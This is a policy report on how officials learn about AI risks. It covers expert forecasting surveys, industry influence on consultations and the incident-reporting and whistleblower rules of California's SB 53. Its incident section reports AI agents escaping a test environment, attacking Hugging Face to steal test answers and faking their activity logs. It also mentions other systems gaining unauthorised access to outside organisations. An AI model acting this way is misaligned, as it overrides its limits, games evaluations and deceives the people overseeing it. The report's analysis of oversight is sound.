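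The Delphi experts put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 from dangerous capabilities alone at 21.5%, although their threshold for deaths was a million instead of 50. Multiplying medians is crude, and the Delphi study also counted catastrophes without deaths or financial losses, such as the end of democracy. Even so, one panel shouldn't rate a small disaster as less likely than another panel rates a huge one. At least one of the panels must be badly wrong, or the two must have understood their questions very differently.

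The order of magnitude matters a great deal to governments that want to set a budget or decide whether to ban something, but less to those that only want to know which subjects to look into. The Delphi study is much better evidence for choosing subjects than for deciding on budgets or bans.

### Specialists and trained forecasters

Knowing a subject well doesn't necessarily make someone good at predicting it. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the four-month Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, it included 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, who had been unusually accurate in earlier forecasting contests.

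The median AI specialist put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The experts also gave a higher chance that some cause, not necessarily AI, would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. A summary on the Longterm Wiki reports 20% for the experts and 9% for the superforecasters, with the largest disagreement over AI. Participants tried to persuade each other, but few changed their views. More rounds of comments would therefore probably not have brought the Delphi experts to agree on catastrophe.

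By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probability each group had given to what happened in AI.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
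| AI's score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The specialists and the superforecasters both expected slower AI progress than there was, and the superforecasters did worse. The specialists' advantage was specific to AI, and over all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as climate technology and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups did no better than simply predicting that nothing would change.

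The superforecasters may have dismissed extinction because they expected AI to stay weak. LEAP gives this explanation some support. Its median expert sees a 10% chance that an AI-related catastrophe kills a tenth of humanity by 2100 if AI progresses rapidly up to 2030, compared with 2% if progress is slow. But among the tournament's participants, accuracy on the short-term questions had almost no correlation with views on long-term risk, and someone who correctly predicts that AI will win a maths medal can still be wrong about whether it will ever escape control.

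LEAP's experts have also underestimated AI. In the spring of 2026, their median forecast was that by the end of the year AI would be able to complete software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours, with an 80% success rate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes by 8 May, before the survey closed.

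In 2025 the same panel gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a handful of famous problems in mathematics. OpenAI published an AI-made solution to one of them in September 2026, about fourteen years before the deadline. That doesn't refute a 60% forecast, but the least optimistic quarter of the panel had put the chance at 30% or less.

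Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts did better, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd scored forecasts of how fast AI would progress, not how dangerous it would be. The results are still a good argument for consulting the industry, because the best recent forecasts came from the kind of company that supplied nine people to the Delphi study.

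The Delphi percentages could also be too low for risks that grow with AI's abilities, if the experts who answered in autumn 2025 expected the same slow progress in AI as other panels did. The questionnaire may have pushed the estimates up, and nobody can say which error is larger.

### How wording changes the answer

The AI Impacts surveys question people who publish research on AI, and they show how much the answers depend on phrasing. *Thousands of AI authors on the future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) describes the 2023 round, which had 2,778 respondents. The survey asked some of them, chosen at random, when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same about every *occupation*. An occupation consists of tasks, so the dates should be close, but the respondents' combined forecast gave an even chance by 2047 for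 tasks and by 2116 for occupations.

The questions about extinction gave an equally odd result. When Grace and colleagues asked for the chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, the median answer was 5%. When they asked another random group for the chance of the same outcome resulting specifically from people's inability to control AI, the median was 10%. A narrower event can't be more likely than a broader one that includes it, so the extra words must have changed how people thought about the question, probably because naming a cause makes a disaster easier to picture.

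If changing a few words can double the probability that AI researchers give to extinction, then the same people will give different answers to a government consultation notice about "dominance" and a survey about "dangerous capabilities". Officials would also be unwise to rely on a single number from any of these surveys.

Readers can misunderstand a survey question even when respondents don't. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported that LEAP's experts saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. Critics pointed out that the survey had asked what share of the panel would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the best description of events. An expert who was certain that 23% would choose it would give the same answer as one who was only guessing. The institute corrected its text, but the error had already been repeated.

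### Giving more weight to accurate experts

Saeri and colleagues gave equal weight to every expert who rated a risk. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed an alternative in the 1980s that gives more weight to experts who prove accurate, and specialists have since used it to assess the risks of nuclear accidents and volcanic eruptions.

Each expert first answers test questions to which the organisers know the answers. For each one, she gives a middle estimate and a range that she is 90% sure contains the truth. Her calibration score is the probability that someone whose confidence was justified would do at least this badly by chance. Her information score is higher if her ranges are narrow, because a very wide range can easily contain the truth while telling the organisers little. Her weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if her calibration is very poor.

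Suppose three experts each answer 20 test questions by giving a range they are 90% sure contains the true answer, and then estimate the chance that a large AI supplier will fail for a whole day next year. If an expert's ranges are sound, about 18 of the 20 will contain the true answer.

| Expert | True answers inside the range | Calibration | Information | Share of the weight | Chance of failure |
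|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 18 | 0.97 | 1.0 | 71% | 4% |
| Bea | 15 | 0.27 | 1.5 | 29% | 10% |
| Carl | 9 | 0.00001 | 3.0 | 0% | 40% |

(The calibration scores also depend on whether the true answers fall above or below the middle estimates, which the table doesn't show.) A simple average of the three estimates gives an 18% chance of failure. Cooke's method gives about 6% because it gives no weight to Carl, who sounded the most precise but was wrong more often than right.

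The method suits this question because suppliers have failed before, so the organisers can write test questions about past failures. An expert who does well on those probably knows something about the next one. AI has never permanently escaped human control, so for that risk the organisers would have to use a substitute, such as questions about AI's benchmark scores. In the tournament, accuracy on short-term questions of that sort was almost no help in judging whose view of extinction to trust.

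Waiting to see which expert is right doesn't help much either. Suppose one expert thinks a catastrophe has a 0.1% chance each year and another thinks 1%. The chance of ten years without one is about 99% under the first estimate and 90% under the second. If ten years do pass without a catastrophe, an official who initially found the two estimates equally believable should lean towards the first by only 52 to 48. Yet the tenfold difference between the estimates could decide whether an expensive rule is worthwhile.

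Cooke's method might still be useful for screening out people like Carl, and for forecasts of the earlier steps towards a catastrophe. For example, an AI system has now broken into another company's computers, so forecasts about the next case can be scored.

### Silence, interests and shared mistakes

Surveys seem to be good at getting experts to name risks they might otherwise keep quiet about out of self-interest. The Delphi study reported answers only for groups, so an expert could name competition between developers as a severe danger without her employer or its rivals finding out. This probably helps explain why two risks that reflect badly on the industry came near the top.

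Surveys also help with harms that no particular group has a reason to report. LEAP's forecasters most often expected a major AI disaster to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. They considered deliberate use of AI as a weapon less likely, although developers had written more to the White House about weapons than about ordinary errors. The panel's experts also estimated a roughly 25% chance that two more of the world's ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progresses rapidly. A company seems unlikely to raise that risk in a reply about permits and power stations.

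Experts have interests too. Nearly all of the Delphi experts work on AI risk, so their funding and reputations depend partly on other people taking it seriously. People who think the subject is overblown are less likely to work in it or to answer a long questionnaire about it. Only 20% of the 826 people the team invited, directly or through colleagues, completed the survey. About 79% of the experts came from Europe or North America. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design but had no influence on the analysis. The survey is useful as a check because its biases differ from a company's, but it isn't neutral.

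The Delphi study is also of little use to governments for judging long-term risks, because it asked only about the five years to 2030. An expert who answered correctly would give a low rating to a harm that takes twenty years to develop. The tournament and LEAP include forecasts as far ahead as 2100, but mostly of extinction and mass death, so slow damage that kills nobody is missing from both.

Experts did not score the danger of shared models because the Repository has no category for it. One expert raised it in a written comment, pointing out that many developers simply switch on a big cloud provider's tool for detecting bias and trust it to work, so a flaw in that tool could affect all of their products. This comment was the survey's most useful contribution on the risk. The categories did include the welfare of AI systems, but the severity scale covered only harm to people, property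 and the environment, so the team warned against reading the low ratings as a sign that the subject is unimportant.

A precise question can similarly exclude relevant events. In May and June 2026, LEAP's experts gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the first release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. The suspension didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models.

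The hardest problem to fix is that experts may all make the same mistake. In the tournament, taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a great deal because individual errors cancelled out, but errors in the same direction don't cancel. Suppose each expert's estimate is typically wrong by 10 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the average of 272 experts will typically be wrong by only 0.6 points. If any two experts' errors have a correlation of 0.3, the average will typically be wrong by about 5.5 points, hardly better than the 6.1 points for nine experts with the same correlation.

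The real correlation is unknown, but it is unlikely to be zero because nearly everyone underestimated AI's progress at the same time. The Delphi experts' views may also have converged as they read each other's comments and the accompanying AI-generated summaries. Saeri and colleagues found many of these experts through conferences, publications and recommendations from other participants, so surveying another 272 people from the same circles would probably add very little.

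## Does what companies say in consultations decide what the rules cover?

Officials can learn about AI risks from expert surveys, academics, their own staff and the news. If they do, a company's silence about a risk may not affect the final rule. That silence matters to the extent that officials rely on companies to tell them what needs regulating.

Many people who study regulation think officials rely on companies too much and worry about regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), set two conditions for capture. A policy must go against the public interest, and industry influence must have caused it. Officials who follow a company's good advice haven't been captured, and neither have officials who write a bad rule on their own. The first condition is hard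 to apply to AI, because the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed named 14 different goals for regulating it. It is easier to ask whether companies change the content of rules, without judging the result.

### Who comments, and whose changes get made

The best-known evidence that companies' comments shape rules predates modern AI. In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee studied 40 rules from four US agencies that had attracted little public attention, using statistics to link the comments on each draft to the changes in the final version. Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, reports that businesses sent 57% of the comments and non-governmental organisations sent 22%, of which only a small part came from public interest groups. The number of comments was the best predictor of influence, and business dominated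 both the comments and the changes.

Wagner and other researchers found a bigger imbalance in the Environmental Protection Agency's rules on hazardous air pollutants. Industry commented on every rule and sent more than 76% of all comments. Public interest groups, even counting state and local regulators, took part in fewer than half of the rulemakings and averaged about 5% of comments. Between the draft and final versions, the agency made more than ten weakening changes per rule and about two strengthening ones.

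These figures don't prove that comments caused the changes. An agency may propose a stricter rule than it wants because it expects to have to weaken it. Companies run the factories, so they may also be right that a requirement won't work. But an official who hears almost entirely from industry will mostly hear reasons to weaken a rule, and some of those reasons will be good.

Rossi and Stack (2023) point out that many US rules draw no comments from individuals or from groups that represent consumers, workers or the environment. An omission by companies would be especially serious in these proceedings, because nobody else on the record would mention the missing risk.

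Well-known AI consultations, at least, have not matched the results from 2006. Most responses to the White House's AI Action Plan notice came from individuals writing about copyright, yet the finished plan gave no guidance on it. So the number of comments can't be what determines the outcome when thousands of people send short ones. The 2006 results probably apply better to an obscure rule, such as one on how hospitals must document their software, than to a national AI strategy.

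### Burying officials in detail

Wagner attributes industry's success to information capture, which means gaining control over a rule by submitting information that is excessive in volume and complexity. This can happen without corrupt or lazy officials, and even if no company intends it.

US law requires an agency to consider every comment on a proposed rule, but doesn't limit a comment's length or require it to be clear. A company that wants to challenge the rule in court later generally has to raise its objections during the comment period, so it has good reason to submit every objection it can think of. The agency could lose the case over any point it fails to answer, so it writes longer and more technical rules to protect itself. Charities then need more time and expertise to follow the argument, and many drop out. Holm and Goodwin (2025), in *Beyond Notice-and-Comment*, describe research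 with a similar result: individuals sent mass comments with little new information, while organised interests sent huge ones that seemed aimed at "packing the record" for later lawsuits.

In the air pollution study, commenters raised an average of 27 significant issues per rule and as many as 121. Suppose four officials have six weeks, or 960 working hours in total, to deal with the comments on a rule about AI in hospitals. They can spend about 35 hours on each issue if there are 27, but only about eight if there are 121. They have no time set aside for a danger that nobody raised, such as every hospital relying on the same model, and the law gives them little reason to make time for it. Levin (2025) explains that about a decade ago the Supreme Court began to treat answering significant comments as a procedural duty of agencies. Agencies have no comparable duty to address dangers that no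 commenter raised.

Information capture is a different problem from omission, but it can make omission worse. A company could send officials 300 accurate pages about its own product and leave them too busy to consider what the pages don't cover.

It isn't clear how much of this applies to AI policy so far. Much of the US consultation on AI has been through requests for information, which come before any rule exists, so companies have no rule to challenge in court and less reason to fill the record with material. The White House also limited responses to 15 pages. Wagner notes that courts' page limits on legal briefs force the parties to pick their best arguments, and a limit on comments should do the same. However, a company that has to keep its submission to 15 pages will probably leave out the risks it cares least about.

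### What AI policy experts see

To learn how AI companies exert influence, Wei and colleagues interviewed people who watch the companies lobby. They held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, mostly American. They showed each interviewee a table of possible channels of influence and asked which ones mattered most in AI policy. The last column of the table below gives an assessment of whether someone who read only the written comments would notice each channel.

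| Channel | Interviews that raised it (of 17) | Visible in written comments? |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting: steering officials towards some problems and away from others | 15 | Partly |
| Advocacy: meetings, dinners, briefings | 13 | Mostly not |
| Academic capture: funding that shapes research | 10 | Mostly not |
| Information management: withholding or selecting information | 9 | Only as a gap |
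| Status: deference to technical experts and famous executives | 7 | No |
| Media capture | 7 | No |
| Information overload | 1 | Yes |

Information overload, which is close to what Wagner described, came up in only one interview, where the example was the many industry comments on a federal risk management framework. The withholding or selective release of information came up in nine. One interviewee said OpenAI had disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models. Another said companies had claimed not to know about working conditions at their data suppliers. These experts worried much more about officials missing information than about overload, so omission looks like the more serious problem in AI.

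The most common answer was agenda-setting, or influencing which risks officials think of as AI risks. One interviewee described companies hosting workshops for policymakers that frame which harms are important. Another said that attention to text and image generators had allowed surveillance and military uses to be ignored. Several worried that companies' voluntary safety practices become the starting point for regulation, as arguably happened when the EU's experts based their Code partly on developers' frameworks. A former congressional staffer said companies prefer to argue about technical details, where officials are bound to lose.

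The experts' answers are informed impressions, not measurements of influence. Wei and colleagues didn't choose the experts at random or interview anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. The table of channels may also have prompted interviewees to name some they wouldn't otherwise have thought of. Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured US AI policy, though many were uneasy about how much influence industry had.

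Most interviewees feared that capture would lead to weak rules or none. This differs from the popular theory that companies would use regulation against competitors, which only three interviews discussed. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, instead worries that laws written specifically for AI will end up protecting the biggest technology companies, because those companies are the best organised to shape them. Dickinson would rather leave AI mostly to general law, such as the law on fraud and negligence, which courts adapt case by case.

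Both worries may be justified, since some companies gain from weak rules and others from strict ones that hurt their rivals. Dickinson's solution wouldn't do much about systemic risks, though, because courts usually act only after someone has been harmed, and they look at one defendant at a time.

### Who supplies the evidence in AI consultations?

If companies controlled AI policy through their submissions, their comments would probably be full of technical evidence that others can't match. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, from November 2026, tests this with 2,664 comments from 40 US proceedings on AI, run by ten agencies. The researchers included only proceedings that had led to some government response, such as guidance or a report. They used a language model to find every source each comment cited, then compared types of commenter at equal comment length.

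| Commenter | Sources cited, compared with a business comment of the same length |
|---|---|
| Universities | 2.4 times as many |
| Civil society organisations | 2.3 times as many |
| Government bodies | 2.2 times as many |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.7 times as many |
| Individuals | 0.6 times as many |

A business comment of typical length cited about four sources, most of them websites. Universities cited roughly eight times as many research articles as businesses did. About half of business comments cited the business's own work, a share not reliably different from that of other groups, and 38 organisations of various types accounted for 55% of all self-citations. The researchers found little support for the idea that public comments *alone* are a means to information capture.

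This is good evidence that companies aren't the only source of research in these proceedings. It is weaker evidence about information capture, because Wagner's account depends on volume and the study compares comments of equal length. Suppose a company sends 100 pages that cite 100 sources, and a university sends ten pages that cite 20. The university has cited twice as many sources per page, but officials have ten times as much to read from the company. The researchers also counted only the first attachment to each submission and removed appended reports, where a company trying to overwhelm an agency might put most of its material.

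Counting businesses and trade associations separately makes industry look less prepared than it is. Associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of individual firms, and the researchers suggest that the two divide the work, with firms describing their experience and associations making the legal case.

The citation count also can't show whether anyone raised a risk. A comment can cite 50 sources on the cost of compliance and none on the risks of AI. A developer could also report an alarming result from its own unpublished tests without citing anything, and that might be the most useful sentence in the proceeding. Citations measure how much public knowledge a commenter brings, but officials mostly need companies for information that isn't public.

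The researchers excluded 10,452 comments shorter than two pages, about three-quarters of those they had collected. At least 8,327 of these came from individuals. Excluding them makes sense in a study of citations, because short comments rarely contain any, but a person can describe losing a job to AI in one paragraph. The study therefore provides very little evidence about the risks that members of the public raised.

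### Answering a comment without acting on it

Even a well-supported comment may not change a rule. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* describes a study by Alexander Love, *Hearing, Not Heeding* (2026), of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. Agencies made no accompanying change to the binding text about two-thirds of the time when they cited a public comment. They often cited comments they then rejected, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that agencies do this to protect themselves in court while keeping their freedom to decide, which fits the legal duty Levin describes.

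An older paper, the Mercatus Center's *When Will They Listen?*, supports the same conclusion. It examined rules with large economic effects and found that agencies made changes on 42% of the issues commenters raised. Requests to clarify wording succeeded more than half the time, but requests to change the substance succeeded significantly less often.

So written comments alone don't determine the rules, and officials who cite a company may be preparing to turn it down. But Love's figure means that about a third of citations did come with a change, which is a lot if the changes were important. And a company that likes the draft wants no change. If an advocacy group asks an agency to add shared-model failures to a rule, a company objects, and the agency leaves the text alone, the company has got what it wanted.

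Rules can also change a great deal for reasons that have little to do with any single comment. Leahey's *Only One-Third of Proposed Regulatory Obligations Survive to the Final Rule* counts the separate commands in a rule instead of comparing whole documents. If two-thirds of the proposed commands don't survive, agencies are changing their minds, but the count alone can't show whether a company, a judge or a new president caused the change.

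### Do risks that other people raise get through?

The risks that companies leave out of their responses would be less likely to be missed if officials listened to everyone else, but Aaronson and Moreno (2025) doubt that officials do. *Lost in Translation* compares AI consultations in the United States, Australia and Colombia on who responded, how governments reached people, and what governments did with the answers.

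The American case, the 2024 consultation on downloadable models to which Meta replied, drew 326 comments, 74% from individuals and 9% from firms. Officials asked nine main questions with 52 sub-questions, and most commenters answered only a few. The official in charge later said the agency had "listened to concerns", but its report didn't show how comments had influenced it.

Colombia's science ministry took comments on its draft AI roadmap for nine days in early 2024 and received 73, more than half from academics and only three from civil society organisations. It published the final version six days after the consultation closed. The ministry told Aaronson and Moreno that it had incorporated relevant contributions, but they found that the final version kept the draft's structure and content and didn't mark any changes.

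Australia did better. It received 510 submissions, held roundtables and a town hall, and published a response linking people's concerns to planned actions, including a temporary expert group to advise on safeguards. The response discussed points from Salesforce, the Insurance Council of Australia and an anonymous individual. Aaronson and Moreno still judged that none of the three governments was truly responsive.

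That seems harsh on Australia, and a government that doesn't explain how it used comments may still have used them. Aaronson and Moreno also didn't trace whether particular risks raised in the comments made it into policy, or test whether companies' points had more influence than other people's. If officials ignored nearly all written comments, companies' comments didn't decide the policy either.

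There is some evidence from outside AI that regulators treat commenters unequally. *The Environmental Justice Movement and Bureaucratic Policymaking* examines a random sample of 182 US rulemakings. Activist pressure affected some policies, but tribal governments and community groups from the places most exposed to pollution were among the least likely to get the substantive changes they asked for. These groups often raise harms to people outside the company, the type that AI companies tend to leave out. When companies don't raise such harms, comments from community groups may be a poor substitute.

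Reports by American state committees show what officials write about when they study AI themselves. Thirty-one states had set up committees on AI, and *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) analysed the 18 reports that these committees had published. In each of nine areas, such as health and education, a report received 0 points if it didn't mention AI's benefits, 1 if it mentioned them briefly and 2 if it discussed them properly. Risks were scored the same way, so benefits and risks could each receive up to 36 points in an area. Benefits scored 30 and risks 21 in government services, while in health the scores were 23 and 17. No report mentioned any risks in agriculture.

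Migineishvili and colleagues also compared the reports with the documents in MIT's AI Risk Repository.

| Risk | Share of Repository documents | Share of state reports |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content | 70% | 61% |
| Misinformation | 46% | 44% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 57% | 13% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 48% | 0% |

The comparison is a bit unfair, as the researchers acknowledge, because the Repository's documents exist to list risks, while the committees were also supposed to help their states benefit from AI. In addition, states have little control over weapons programmes. But most of the missing risks could do enormous harm, and the reports suggest that officials don't automatically fill the gaps that companies leave.

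What companies say in consultations doesn't easily explain the pattern. The big developers told the White House about weapons and cyberattacks and said almost nothing about discrimination, while the state committees did roughly the opposite. The developers were addressing a different audience, most of the state reports came out before the White House asked its question, and the comparison doesn't show what companies told the committees. Still, if developers' priorities decided what officials cover, one would expect some sign of it in these reports. The only clear match is that neither the developers nor the committees said much about AI escaping human control.

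### Before the draft and after the comments

Companies have other ways to influence a rule, and most leave fewer traces than a comment. Wagner quotes a company official who spent about nine months turning the firm's operating practices into a 300-page document that included a draft regulation. The company gave it to the Environmental Protection Agency before the agency had really started work, and the official said it had a "tremendous impact". A researcher who compared the agency's proposal with its final rule would miss this influence, because the company's ideas were already in the proposal.

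Companies can still influence a rule after the comment period ends. The White House reviews important rules before agencies issue them, and interest groups can lobby the reviewers. Haeder and Yackee, in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, studied more than 1,500 reviewed rules and found that lobbying was associated with changes, which were more likely when only business groups lobbied. Lawsuits give companies another chance to change a rule. Wagner describes a rule on wood preservatives that drew comments from 267 people and groups, only three of whom went to court. Two environmental groups that had won changes through their comments didn't join the lawsuit, and the litigation undid some of those changes.

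Agencies sometimes issue rules without a comment period, though they may still meet with companies. Minovi and Choiniere (2025) found in *Access Denied* that six US science agencies skipped the comment period for 182 of the roughly 600 final rules they issued in the first six months of the current Trump administration.

In AI policy, companies have far more capacity for these meetings than anyone else. Wei and colleagues cite a count showing that industry hired 85% of the lobbyists working on AI issues in Washington in 2023. One of their interviewees, at a European think tank, thought the period before officials draft a law was potentially the most important, because it fixes what the law will look like. That period also fixes what officials will ask everyone else. In the EU, large-scale discrimination became an optional risk in the Code after months in which developers had workshops with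 the drafters that most other groups couldn't attend.

Written comments are therefore probably a minor way for AI companies to influence what rules cover, so even a perfect study of them would miss most of the companies' influence. A company that leaves a risk out of its submission may have explained it to officials in a meeting, or may have used the meeting to persuade them that the risk doesn't matter.

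An omission also matters more when no one else could have reported the risk. Advocacy groups and academics can document discrimination without a developer's help, so if a rule ignores it, officials usually can't blame companies for not telling them. But if a developer's unreleased model behaves dangerously in an internal test, the developer may be the only one who knows. In that case, being sceptical of lobbyists won't help officials learn of the risk.

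No AI consultation so far has left a record complete enough for anyone to trace a risk from a company's first conversation with officials to the final text. The EU published every draft of its Code but no minutes of the developers' workshops. The White House published the responses and the final plan, but none of the drafts.

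## Which ways of asking bring out the risks that companies leave out?

Officials have to choose a method based on why a risk is missing. If fifty firms have each seen one odd failure, none of them is hiding anything, so a law protecting whistleblowers wouldn't help. If a developer is hiding a bad test result, a better-worded question probably won't bring it out. Hardly anyone has tested these methods on AI, so much of the evidence comes from other fields.

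### Pooling what each firm sees

In 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but about six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake on the same approach and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The United States then set up a system in which pilots from every airline report near-misses in confidence to NASA, which has no power to punish them. It's hard to say how many crashes the system has prevented, because flying became safer for other reasons too, but it directly addresses failures too rare for one firm to recognise as a pattern.

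AI has no reporting system that broad. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies only to developers of the largest models, those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets a stricter reporting deadline, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley.

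| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe it happened |
| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
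| First yearly summary of incidents | Due from January 2027 | Due from January 2028 |

Both laws define an incident in nearly the same way. Under SB 53, a developer has to report four things:

- Someone gains access to, alters or steals a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and this leads to death or injury.
- A "catastrophic risk" comes true and does harm. This means a single incident that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. In that incident, the model must have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control.
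- People lose control of a model and someone is hurt or killed.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

So a developer doesn't have to report the theft of its most advanced model if nobody has been hurt yet.

Officials soon had to apply the definition to a real case. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face to try to steal the answers to the test. According to the news site Mission Local, about 1,200 agents found a shared message board and 700 joined the attack. An official from the Office of Emergency Services told a hearing on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting.

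*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains why officials said the attack wasn't reportable. Three of the four categories require kinds of actual harm that this attack didn't cause. The fourth requires deception, and in July outsiders couldn't tell whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. In late August, METR and Redwood Research, two research organisations that OpenAI had given access, reported that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. That makes deception much easier to argue, though a developer could still dispute that the incident showed a higher catastrophic risk. By then, officials had already made their decision. As Arnold and Llerena point out, reports are meant to supply this kind of information, so it makes little sense to require it first.

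Even a compulsory report would have contained little. SB 53 requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. Officials wouldn't have learned from it how hard the test environment was to escape, or whether the developer had seen earlier warning signs. OpenAI staff disclosed some details of the Hugging Face attack at a security conference, Fortune (2026) reported in August.

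Nobody outside government knows how many incidents developers have reported under SB 53. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a portal where developers and the public can report incidents, but it gives no counts. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the August hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". Later incidents at Anthropic and Meta, in which AI systems gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, didn't fall under the law either. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face attack was reportable under the EU's AI Act but that future incidents may not be.

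After the attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The attack was already public by then, so a stricter duty to report it would have placed little burden on OpenAI. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates each year to the law's definitions of a frontier model and its developer, but not to its definition of an incident. New York's new oversight office, by contrast, can add reporting requirements by regulation.

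The hospital software that ranks strokes as routine would probably fall outside these laws even if it killed hundreds of people, because the model would only have made mistakes, not built a weapon, committed a crime or escaped anyone's control. The software vendors would hear the complaints, but they don't train frontier models, so they have no duty to report. A harm that builds up slowly also has no single incident to report.

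A wider duty would bring in many false alarms. Suppose 50 vendors each serve 1,000 hospitals or offices, and each of these reports one near-miss a year. Officials would get 50,000 reports, of which perhaps five describe the serious failure. At ten minutes a report, reading them would take about five full-time staff. A government can afford this, but people who read 10,000 harmless reports for each serious one may well overlook it, so they would need a good way to group similar reports.

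### Getting out what a company already knows

Employees are the obvious source when a company knows about a danger and keeps quiet. SB 53 bars developers from punishing certain employees for telling the state's attorney general, a federal authority or their own managers about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If an employee sues and shows that reporting contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

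SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who was eligible. An engineer on another team who notices that anyone could steal the company's best model would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects people who report that an employer has broken the law, and many AI dangers break no law. SB 53 also doesn't protect employees who go to journalists.

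The attorney general's first yearly summary of these reports isn't due until 2027, so there is no evidence yet on how well the protections work. Research on fraud suggests that protection alone may not be enough. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies and found that employees had exposed about a sixth of them. In healthcare, where a whistleblower can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, employees exposed 41%, compared with 14% in other industries. SB 53 offers no reward, and one would be harder to design for AI risks because a danger that hasn't yet hurt anyone produces no money to share.

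SB 53 also requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks it makes them publish, and to summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. Outsiders can then compare what a company promised with what it did. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, alleged that OpenAI had released a model without safeguards its own framework required, according to Fortune (2026). *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in September the group alleged OpenAI hadn't published risk assessments it had committed to, including for loss of control. These are allegations, not findings by the state, but outsiders couldn't have made them without the published framework.

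However, a company largely writes its own framework, and the law covers only catastrophic risks. A developer that has never thought about discrimination or shared dependence can still comply. Developers must also send California a regular summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Arnold and Llerena warn that duties like this one can discourage careful assessment if the law sets no minimum standard, because a company can avoid an awkward report by doing a weaker assessment or none.

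An independent auditor could check whether a company has done this. All three state laws on frontier models rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Illinois goes further by requiring yearly independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). No audits have taken place under that law, so their value is unknown.

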